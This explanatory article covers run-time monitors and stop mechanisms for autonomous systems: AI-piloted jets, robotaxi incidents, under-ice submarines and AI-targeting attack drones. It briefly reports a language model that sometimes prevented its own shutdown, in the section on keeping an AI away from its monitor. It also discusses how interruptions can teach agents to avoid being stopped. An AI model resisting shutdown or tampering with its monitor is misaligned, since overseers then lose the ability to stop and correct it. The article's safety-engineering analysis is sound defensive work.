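The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if no pilot had to step in during those flights, the true rate of interventions could still be as high as about 13 percent of flights. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not test one fixed system. Kohler gives no count of automatic safety trips. If the pilots never touched the switch, that may be because the agents flew very well or because the monitors acted first.

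The flights continued after the announcement, and on May 2, 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat for a mock dogfight. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Fortune (2024) reported the same month that some of the agents were already beating human pilots.

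### Fleet jets and jets with no pilot

In April 2026, the X-62A's AI agents used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 interceptions of other aircraft over eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) describes in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that Lockheed Martin had also tested missile-evasion software on the jet, again with pilots on board who could disengage it.

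A second series of tests in April 2026 tried "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A monitor of this kind protects against a faulty AI but not against a user who sets the limits too wide.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of several F-16s that the Air Force had converted from its standard fleet. The conversion kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot in the cockpit can flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

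All these jets carry a person who can take over when the AI is cut off. Thurling and Landers pointed out in 2001 that a test aircraft with a pilot on board needs no flight termination system. A drone out of radio contact has no one to take over, so it needs a backup that can fly it without human help.

The Air Force has also flown AI agents on an uncrewed jet, though it has published less about the safeguards. In July 2023, the XQ-58A Valkyrie flew for three hours under what the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* calls a "multi-layer safety framework". Thomas (2024), in slides on an MIT website, lists the layers for tests of AI agents on another drone. The drone trimmed commands that were too large and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went beyond a limit. The agent had a duplicate of that check and could disable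 itself. A remote pilot could also disable the agent at any time, but this last layer needs a link.

### Why a simple monitor can supervise a complicated pilot

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the general method in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex design, a complicated controller that nobody can fully check runs the machine for as long as a simple, well-tested controller could still rescue it. Many times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

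1. The untrusted controller, here the AI, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine by the next check.
3. It then predicts whether the backup controller could bring the machine to safety from there without crossing a limit.
4. If the backup could, the AI's command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can save it, and the monitor accepts only commands that keep it in such a state, the backup can always save it. The monitor doesn't have to check why the AI chose a command or whether the command is otherwise any good. The argument therefore holds for any AI, including one that is trying to crash the machine. It assumes that the sensors are accurate, that the prediction matches how the machine moves, and that the backup works.

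Suppose an AI pilot is diving at 200 metres per second toward a minimum altitude. The backup takes one second to roll the wings level, then pulls up along a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres, at an acceleration of about four times gravity. If the dive is at angle *a* below the horizon and the speed stays constant, the jet loses 200 × sin *a* metres during the roll and 1,000 × (1 − cos *a*) metres during the pull-up.

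| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35 m | 15 m | 50 m |
| 30° | 100 m | 134 m | 234 m |
| 60° | 173 m | 500 m | 673 m |

At 500 metres above the minimum height, the monitor can let a 30-degree dive continue, because the backup could still level the jet out 266 metres above the minimum. In a 60-degree dive from the same height, the jet would drop 173 metres below the minimum before the backup levelled it out. In the steeper dive, the monitor therefore has to take over at least 673 metres above the minimum, plus the height the jet would lose before the next check, which is about 17 metres if the monitor checks ten times a second.

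The monitor's check takes a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a neural network. ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the approach into a standard practice called F3269, which covered drones when it was published in 2017 and was extended to other aircraft in 2021. It describes how to surround an untrusted "complex function" with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A manufacturer can then concentrate its safety evidence on those parts, though it still has to show that the recovery works from every state in which the switch might activate it.

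### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Most F-16s in US service already have a run-time monitor, which supervises human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard turns can make pilots faint or lose their sense of direction, and that flying into the ground has been the leading cause of death in the F-16. The monitor, called the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

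The Air Force began fitting the system in 2014. By mid-2019 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited it with saving eight pilots in seven jets. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona fainted in a hard turn and his jet dived toward the ground. His instructor, flying another aircraft, radioed him to recover, but the system pulled the jet up before the student was fully awake.

These rescues are better evidence for run-time monitors than anything the X-62A has produced, because they happened in real emergencies when nobody else could fly the aircraft. But they are only the system's successes, and a full assessment would also include the times it failed to act or acted unnecessarily.

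The collision-avoidance system's designers worried a great deal about needless interventions. Their first aim was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, and would soon do so if it kept interrupting low-level flying. These priorities and the off switch make sense for human pilots who want to survive. Designers of a monitor over an AI pilot cannot assume that the AI wants to survive, and they have no reason to let it override the monitor.

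### Blending the commands

A sudden switch from pilot to backup can spoil a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler monitor, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. It continually simulates the backup manoeuvre from the jet's current position and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. In the dive at 500 metres, that margin would be 266 metres at 30 degrees and minus 173 metres at 60 degrees. The simulation must also end in a state that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight, because a manoeuvre that is safe for ten seconds might still lead to a crash soon after.

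The margin determines a number between 0 and 1, written λ, which rises as the jet gets closer to the limit. At 0 the pilot's command goes through unchanged, and at 1 the backup has full control. In between, the jet carries out a mixture of the two commands. For example, if the pilot commands 8 g, the backup commands 1 g and λ is 0.25, a simple weighted average gives 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25 g.

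The team flew 14 scenarios in five flights, with limits on g-force, maximum and minimum altitude, and position on the map. Guardrails kept the jet within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This was a demanding test, because a pilot who knows the limits can push against them harder than most faults would. Still, 14 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19 percent. The pilot in these flights was also human, while Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise AI pilots as well. An AI pilot may push against a limit in ways no test pilot would think of.

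### Keeping the AI away from its monitor

The Simplex argument also assumes that the AI cannot change the monitor. Whether this is true depends mainly on what hardware the monitor runs on, who can write to it, and whether it controls the actuators directly.

If the monitor shares a computer with the AI, a crash or overload can stop both. On the X-62A, the AI runs on the experimental computers, and Calspan describes the automatic monitor as "quad-redundant", meaning it has four parallel channels so that one failure doesn't disable it. Sensors need backups too, because a monitor with a wrong altitude reading can let a dangerous dive continue. Thurling and Landers list four gyros on the F-16 that measure how fast the jet rotates.

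The AI also must not be able to change the monitor's program or limits. This is easier to ensure for a dogfighting agent than for a general-purpose one. Shield AI told The Aviationist that its software receives readings from the aircraft's systems and deals only with manoeuvring and the use of weapons. An agent that can only output flight commands cannot edit files or settings, but a large language model that controls a robot through software tools may be able to. In Palisade Research's robot-dog experiment, the language model sometimes prevented its own shutdown, though less often when it was explicitly instructed to allow it.

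An instruction works only if the model follows it, so it is a first layer, like the dogfighting agents' trained-in rules. Removing the model's access to the shutdown mechanism works whatever the model has learned. The designer can also check access by reading the permissions, but has to run trials to measure the effect of an instruction.

Finally, the monitor needs direct authority over the controls. If it can only signal the AI to stop or warn a distant operator, the AI still controls the aircraft. The AI's commands should reach the motors only through the monitor or a switch that the monitor controls. Athena's stop board has this authority because it cuts power to the motors. A flight monitor needs more authority because it has to keep the aircraft in the air after disconnecting the AI.

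Rüb and Gerhards (2026) propose a similar design for much cheaper machines in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*. A fixed, non-AI layer checks every action before the machine carries it out, and can prevent a robot arm from moving outside its safe range or a boiler from overheating. They analysed the design but did not test it. Checking actions one at a time also works better for a boiler than for a jet, where a command that looks harmless can leave the aircraft, two seconds later, too low for the backup to recover.

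An owner can still leave out the monitor, just as they can leave out Athena's stop board. But the Air Force has good reason to keep the X-62A's monitors, because its own pilots are on board and it has only one such aircraft.

### What an AI learns from being interrupted

A monitor can also affect what the AI learns, if the AI trains on flights that the monitor cut short. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University asked when people can repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption.

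They imagined a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outdoors and brings it in. Suppose fetching a box earns 10 points, sorting one earns 6, an interrupted trip earns nothing, and it rains on half the trips. Going out then earns an average of 5 points, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

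Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods both estimate how many points each action will lead to, but they treat the next step differently:

- Sarsa uses the action that actually followed. Half the time that was a forced return worth nothing, so it values going out at 5 and learns to stay in.
- Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, even if someone prevented the robot from taking it. It values going out at 10 and keeps going out.

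Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the same behaviour as it would without interruptions, and that a small change to Sarsa gives it the same property. They also found a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The proofs assume that the agent keeps exploring and gets enough uninterrupted experience. They cover what it learns in the long run and don't guarantee how it behaves before then.

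The results have little bearing on a trained model whose weights no longer change. Such a model learns nothing lasting from a stop, so interruptions cannot gradually teach it to resist. But if training has already left it inclined to resist, the theorem does not remove that inclination. Palisade's language model could respond to an expected shutdown without any further learning.

The theorem is more relevant to the X-62A's developers, who update their agents with flight data and can fly them again within hours. If they retrain an agent on flights that ended in a safety trip, it might learn to keep clear of the limit, as intended. It might also learn to avoid useful manoeuvres that the monitor tends to interrupt, just as the robot stopped going outside.

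## Driverless cars and a submarine for which stopping was dangerous

When the AI flying a jet fails, the backup has to keep the jet in the air. A driverless car can brake, and it won't fall over as a walking humanoid might. The hard part is deciding where the car should stop, and sometimes whether it should stop at all.

A "minimal risk condition" is the state a driverless car should reach by itself when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term overstates how safe the car is. The car only has to be stopped and stable, with a reduced risk of a crash, and that may not be the safest state it could have reached.

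### A kerb, a live lane and a railway crossing

When a driverless car stops at a kerb, passengers can get out and traffic can pass. If it stops in a traffic lane, another driver may run into it, or an ambulance may get stuck behind it. If it stops on a railway crossing, it is in the path of a train that may need more than a kilometre to stop.

If a fault appears just before a railway crossing, the car should brake, but if it is already on the rails, it should usually keep going. At 30 km/h, it needs about two seconds to clear 15 metres of track. A rule that always stops the car at once could leave it in the path of a train.

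Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged mostly to General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) released describes three levels at which the car had to stop:

| What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Something that puts safe driving at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| Part of the main driving system, so a backup takes over | Slows gradually and steers clear of risky places such as intersections |
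| The whole main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The worse the fault, the fewer stopping places the car can reach. A lost connection alone need not reduce that number, because the car can still detect its surroundings and steer.

### The car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car with no one on board. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her with a front wheel.

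Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Their findings, together with Koopman's reconstruction from them, give this sequence:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see it pulling over |
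| 5.8 seconds | A wheel fault triggers another stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Exponent traced the movement to two errors. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors that the collision software relied on. The software placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but its programmed response to this side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on.

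Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind the crash, so a watchdog would have had nothing to detect. The collision software also relied on the driving system's tracking of objects, so one mistake about the woman's position affected both. The wheel check finally stopped the car because her body was resisting its movement and one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

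Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects. This car paused for a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected within five seconds. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were reacting to heavy criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. Waiting in the lane does carry a risk. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing another serious injury, and that moving would certainly cause one if someone were under the car. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. That is a reasonable assumption after a sensor fault on an empty road, but not after the car has hit an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian.

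About eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews used the car's connection to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman. Without a connection, the crews would have needed another way to make sure the car didn't move again.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In November the company recalled software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying the defect could make a car pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

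### The cars that waited for an answer

A power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025, and videos showed Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars were designed to treat an intersection with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm its choice before going ahead. With so many signals out at once, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

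A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers need 30 seconds for each request, and so answer 40 a minute between them. If the cars normally send ten a minute, hardly any wait. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait five minutes for its answer.

Waymo blames this backlog, not a loss of connection, for the delays. The effect on a car at an intersection is much the same, because a working link doesn't help if nobody is free to reply. Waymo still had enough contact with its fleet to suspend the service, tell the cars to pull over and park, and bring them back to their depots in waves.

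A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately. Waiting may be safe for one car when its software is uncertain how to proceed, but a hundred cars waiting on the same road can block fire engines.

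Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It began sending all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders. The software change should shorten the queue of requests, but it removes some human checks, and any car that still needs an answer will have to wait for it.

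In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage because it could cut the mobile network as well as the power. Waymo might then be unable to order its cars to park.

### Rules that assume a connection

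California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026, and is phasing them in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on stopping:

- The company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, over a two-way link.
- When officials close off an emergency area, the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.
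- First responders must have access to a manual override.
- The company must report cases in which a vehicle becomes immobilised.

The deadlines apply to the company, which can meet them only for vehicles it can reach. If a car loses its connection and stops inside a closed area, it won't receive the order to leave. The manual override is then the most useful of these provisions, because a firefighter at the scene can use it without the company's network.

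The state's 2018 rules already described a minimal risk condition as one a car enters automatically when its driving system fails. A lost connection isn't necessarily such a failure, since the driving system may still be working. The DMV's announcement of the new rules gives no limit on how long a car may keep driving without a connection.

The 2026 rules also allow heavy-duty vehicles, those over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), for the first time (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). A long truck has fewer places to pull over than a robotaxi, so it may have to drive further before it can stop safely.

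UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer themselves along motorways with someone in the driver's seat. If that person doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must slow to a stop, normally after waiting at least ten seconds. The rule keeps the car from waiting indefinitely, but stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous too.

### An abort under 250 metres of ice

The British research submarine Autosub2 worked in places where nobody could fetch it. It was 6.7 metres long, weighed 3.6 tonnes and followed a route its operators had programmed before launch. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so the operators communicated with it by sound, which worked only at short range.

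The submarine was slightly buoyant and had to keep moving to stay down, so it would float up if it lost all power. If it detected a critical failure, its abort system could drop a weight to bring it to the surface. The system also released a beacon on a 15-metre cable that sent out a sound pulse once a minute. A ship could locate the beacon from as far as 30 km away.

In open water, surfacing is a good safe state, because the submarine can report its position by satellite and wait for a ship. But even there, a submarine can fail to surface. During an earlier trial, a faulty height sensor let Autosub2 plough into the seabed. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, the submarine dropped its weight but had collected too much mud to rise.

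In February 2005, the submarine Autosub2 completed a mission in which it travelled 53 km beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. On the next mission, the ship picked up the submarine's emergency beacon. According to Griffiths and Trembanis in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, Autosub2 had stopped about 15 km from the open sea, under 250 metres of ice. The team knew where it was but had to abandon it.

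Investigators couldn't examine the submarine, so they estimated how likely each possible cause was. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. The inquiry estimated a 52 percent chance that the original fault came from manufacture or assembly, 25 percent from maintenance, 14 percent from design and 7 percent from operations. It criticised the design team for having no formal procedure for assessing reliability and risk.

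If Autosub2 lost power, no onboard rule could have brought it back. If it instead received an abort command, it may still have been able to move, in which case the safety response itself trapped it against the ice.

Griffiths and Trembanis illustrate how much the surroundings matter with a fault from 1999. Seven hours into a mission in the North Sea, a software bug sent the earlier Autosub1 round and round in an oval. The crew easily found it by listening for its sound signal. One expert then estimated the chance of losing a submarine to the same bug in four settings:

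| Setting | Estimated chance of loss |
|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% |
| Under sea ice | 10% |
| Under an ice shelf | 70% |

These are one person's judgements, but the difference between open water and an ice shelf would remain enormous even if they were several times too high or too low. A ship can often break through sea ice to reach a submarine. To reach one under an ice shelf, the crew would have to drill with hot water, which is very expensive and works only if they know exactly where the submarine is.

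### Changing the safe state along the way

Autosub2 would have needed about two and a half hours to travel the 15 km back to open water at its usual 1.7 metres per second. If a fault had left its motor with only a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, turning back would have saved the submarine half the time, while floating up under the ice would almost never have saved it. In open water, the same fault would be a good reason to surface at once.

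Another option is to stop and wait. In 1996 the Canadian submarine Theseus travelled 350 km under Arctic ice. According to Marine Technology Magazine (2016), when Theseus failed to pick up a navigation beacon near the end, it parked under the ice until its operators told it to continue to the launch hole. This worked because they could still send it commands. A submarine parked far under an ice shelf, where commands could not get to it, would wait until its battery ran out.

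Returning can also go wrong, as it did for drones that flew away from home. During trials of Autosub3, the successor to Autosub2, a homing error could have kept the submarine on its last heading indefinitely. The operators stopped it with an acoustic command, and Griffiths and Trembanis note that the operators were lucky to have a ship fast enough to catch up.

In 2009, the submarine Autosub3 made several missions under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier. Each began with five hours in open water, where the operators could watch for problems and still send an abort. *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity* (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012) reports that contact ended once the submarine was more than 5 km under the ice. On one mission it hit the ice about 55 km in, freed itself and came back with minor damage. If it had automatically aborted to the surface then, it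 would probably have been lost.

The five-hour check catches early faults, but the 1999 bug took at least seven hours to appear. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues acknowledge in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (2009) that any significant technical failure deep under the ice would have meant losing the submarine. Another research submarine, Ran, later disappeared under Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier. It too followed a programmed route without continuous contact, according to The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*.

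A designer can program a different response for each part of a journey, but the machine then has to detect which part it is in. Autosub2's position error was typically below 0.2 percent of the distance travelled, or 30 metres after 15 km, so it could normally have determined whether it was under the ice, unless its navigation system had failed. Cruise's car already had different responses for different collisions, and it carried out the wrong one because it had located the woman incorrectly.

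When a machine cannot reliably detect what situation it is in, the designer can choose the response that would do less harm if it were wrong. A car that waits five seconds after a collision when it could have moved delays some traffic, but moving needlessly may kill someone. The crew of a submarine that tries to drive home when it could have surfaced may face a longer search, but they lose the submarine if it surfaces under an ice shelf.

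Whether stopping or moving is the less harmful mistake can change while the machine waits. Waiting five seconds at a dark intersection does little harm, but waiting ten minutes may hold up an ambulance, so a waiting car needs a time limit and somewhere to go when it expires. After a collision, the same time limit could send the car forward with someone still underneath, so the car should stay still until a person has checked that nobody is there.

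## Attack drones that carry AI and no antenna

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian attack drone flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front line. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that the drone had no human pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

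The ice above the submarine Autosub2 put it out of reach, whereas this drone had no antenna, so even the people who launched it could not have ordered it to turn back.

### What investigators found in the wreckage

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia builds in large numbers. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that its operators had programmed it to fly to one particular petrol station, and that software on board then picked the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Several findings led them to this conclusion, and some are much stronger evidence than others:

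| Finding | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody steered the drone by radio | It could have flown to stored coordinates |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | None was sending video to a pilot | A drone on a stored route is silent too |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone processed images on board | It may have used them only to navigate |
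| Terrain images in the computer's memory | It found its way by landmarks | This is about the route, not the target |
| Code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack | Software could pick a target | The list doesn't show what it picked on this flight |

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) accepts that a missing antenna alone is weak evidence that a drone selects its own targets, because autopilots have flown to stored coordinates for decades. It argues that a drone that only did this would have no use for a Jetson. That goes too far, because DroneXL also describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, which used a Jetson to compare camera images with stored terrain so that it could fly through jamming. A drone could navigate that way and still hit a fixed point, so the case for on-board target selection depends mainly on the code.

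Investigators could read the code because it wasn't encrypted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says they examined computers from this attack and from test drones that had come down intact. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, notes that the report doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters and Nvidia have therefore confirmed the hardware, but the account of the code comes from officials in Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

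Other evidence fits their account. On July 3, three days before the strike, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

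The drone's independence was limited. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". People chose the petrol station and the kinds of object to attack, and the software had to find one of those objects when the drone arrived.

### What jamming does to a stop command

A receiver can read a radio signal only if the signal stands out from the background noise, and jamming raises that noise. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if a drone is 10 km from its pilot's transmitter and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. This comparison ignores hills and the shape of the antennas, but it explains why pilots tend to lose an attack drone near its target, which is far from them and close to the enemy.

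Satellite positioning signals are even easier to jam because they come from about 20,000 km away and are very faint on arrival. A drone that loses them may at least detect the loss. Spoofing, which means sending false signals that the receiver accepts as real, can be worse because the receiver keeps reporting a position that is wrong. If a false signal makes the drone calculate that it is 5 km east of its true position, its geofence is effectively 5 km out of place.

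If an attack drone flew home whenever it lost its radio signal, the enemy could turn it back by jamming that signal. An army that expects jamming therefore has a strong reason to make its drones continue their missions without one.

Attack drones need to work without a pilot's help when jammers cut their link. An account in the AI Incident Database describes a Ukrainian attack on a building in Borysivka. Russian jammers had cut the link to earlier drones and made them crash. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. One soldier picked out the building through the drone's camera, and a second checked it against a digital map. The pilot then flipped a switch, and the AI flew the rest of the way on its own.

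In this arrangement, which soldiers call "last-mile" guidance, a person still chooses the target. Ukrainian firms sell it as a compact module that fits many machines, from small drones to gun turrets on ground vehicles, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) reports that European manufacturers have also added camera navigation for places where satellite positioning fails.

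Last-mile guidance still needs a working link until the pilot has found the target. It also needs a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets. On-board target selection removes both requirements. Kramer notes that it can also be more accurate than flying to coordinates, because the drone can correct its aim using its camera.

### What the sender gives up

Jamming doesn't affect a drone with no receiver, but its own side can't send it commands either. The US Navy regained control of its stray Fire Scout helicopter through a second ground station, which would not have worked with the Molniya because it had no receiver.

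The loss matters because the situation can change during the flight. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes more than eight minutes to cover the 14 km from the front line to Zaporizhzhia. In that time an ambulance could pull in at the petrol station, or the launch crew could notice that they had loaded the wrong address. With a radio, the crew could at least try to call the drone off.

A recall control probably would not have saved anyone on July 6, though, because it helps bystanders only if the sender wants to spare them. The city's acting mayor said Russian drones hit its petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to July 27, killing four people. Local air defence officials believe Russia was deliberately testing its autonomous drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices.

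Most of the stops in earlier cases had to be hard to disable, whether by a careless owner, an AI with too many permissions, or something similar. This drone's makers hadn't fitted a remote stop at all.

### What can still end the flight

People under the flight path can try to shoot the drone down. It has no command link to jam, and they can't find it by listening for transmissions, so they have to spot it some other way first. Ukrainian defenders have managed this at least once. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) includes a picture from a video of an AI-equipped Molniya that they shot down over Zaporizhzhia. One interception doesn't show how many such drones get through.

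Defenders are turning to AI too. The Ukrainian drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. If it works, it will bring down attack drones that nobody can recall.

Simple barriers can also help. A photograph in Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* shows netting on the front of a nursery in the Russian city of Belgorod, put up to protect it from Ukrainian drones. In Zaporizhzhia, an apartment building blocked the drone from reaching the propane tanks, but the explosives still went off and killed people on the ground. Stopping an attack drone doesn't make it safe unless its warhead is also harmless or far from people.

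An empty battery has the same drawback, because the drone comes down wherever it is, as the Army's lost Shadow did. Some of the Molniyas fell without exploding and stayed largely intact. That helped investigators, but a drone lying in a street with a live warhead is still dangerous.

The crew can also set a timer or a boundary before launch. Suppose they allow 12 minutes for the eight-minute flight, in case of a headwind. If the drone arrives on time and finds nothing to hit, it has more than three minutes left and can fly another six kilometres while searching. A tighter limit would reduce that distance but end more flights before they reached the target. A boundary limits the search area directly, unless the enemy spoofs the satellite signals or the drone mistakes one street for another.

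It is not publicly known whether the Molniya had a timer or a boundary. Officials described the terrain images and the list of targets on its computer. Either limit would have made little difference on July 6, because the drone crashed close to the place its operators had chosen.

### The Swedish test

An AI also picked the target in the January strike on the Swedish test range, during BAE Systems Bofors's demonstration with Scaleout. Amir reported the strike in September 2026. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Amir's article, describes a small drone flying over snow and finding several objects. The drone's software rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive on it.

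People had drawn the map that the drone relied on, set its limits and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by, and the testers kept the connection up throughout, although the AI did not need it to find and attack the vehicle and nobody used it to intervene. The testers could presumably have called off the attack until the last moment.

In both cases, people chose a place and software selected an object there. The Swedish flight was safer because the link worked and the range was empty. A boundary alone gives little protection in a city, because an area that includes a petrol station's pumps also includes people.

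The test is weak evidence of how reliable the software is. The published accounts describe one strike, and one success is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 95 percent. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the hit in its press release about the event. The test also does not show what the drone would have done if the link had failed, because the link never failed.

The term "NATO-backed" can also mislead. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains that a NATO programme had selected Scaleout, a spin-off from the university, for its work on AI and cybersecurity. This support for the company doesn't mean that NATO ordered the strike or has adopted the weapon.

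Machines that pick a target inside a chosen area predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack a radar whose position was unknown at launch. But a radar is easier to identify because it transmits, and few civilians carry one. A drone that relies on a camera has to distinguish a propane tank or a military truck from similar-looking objects, which leaves far more room for error.

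### A cable instead of a radio

Some attack drones avoid jamming and still keep a pilot by trailing a thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool as they fly. The fibre carries the camera's pictures to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone as pulses of light. Radio noise doesn't affect light inside a fibre, so the pilot can see the target and break off the attack until impact.

The cable limits where the drone can go. It has to be longer than the straight-line distance to the target, because the drone rarely flies straight and the crew rarely launches from the edge of the front. The drone also has to carry the whole spool from the start. If cable and spool weigh 100 grams per kilometre, a 20-kilometre flight uses 2 kg that could have gone to a bigger battery or warhead. The fibre can also snag on a tree or snap in a tight turn. Once it breaks, the drone can't receive commands, so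 it needs a lost-link rule like any other drone.

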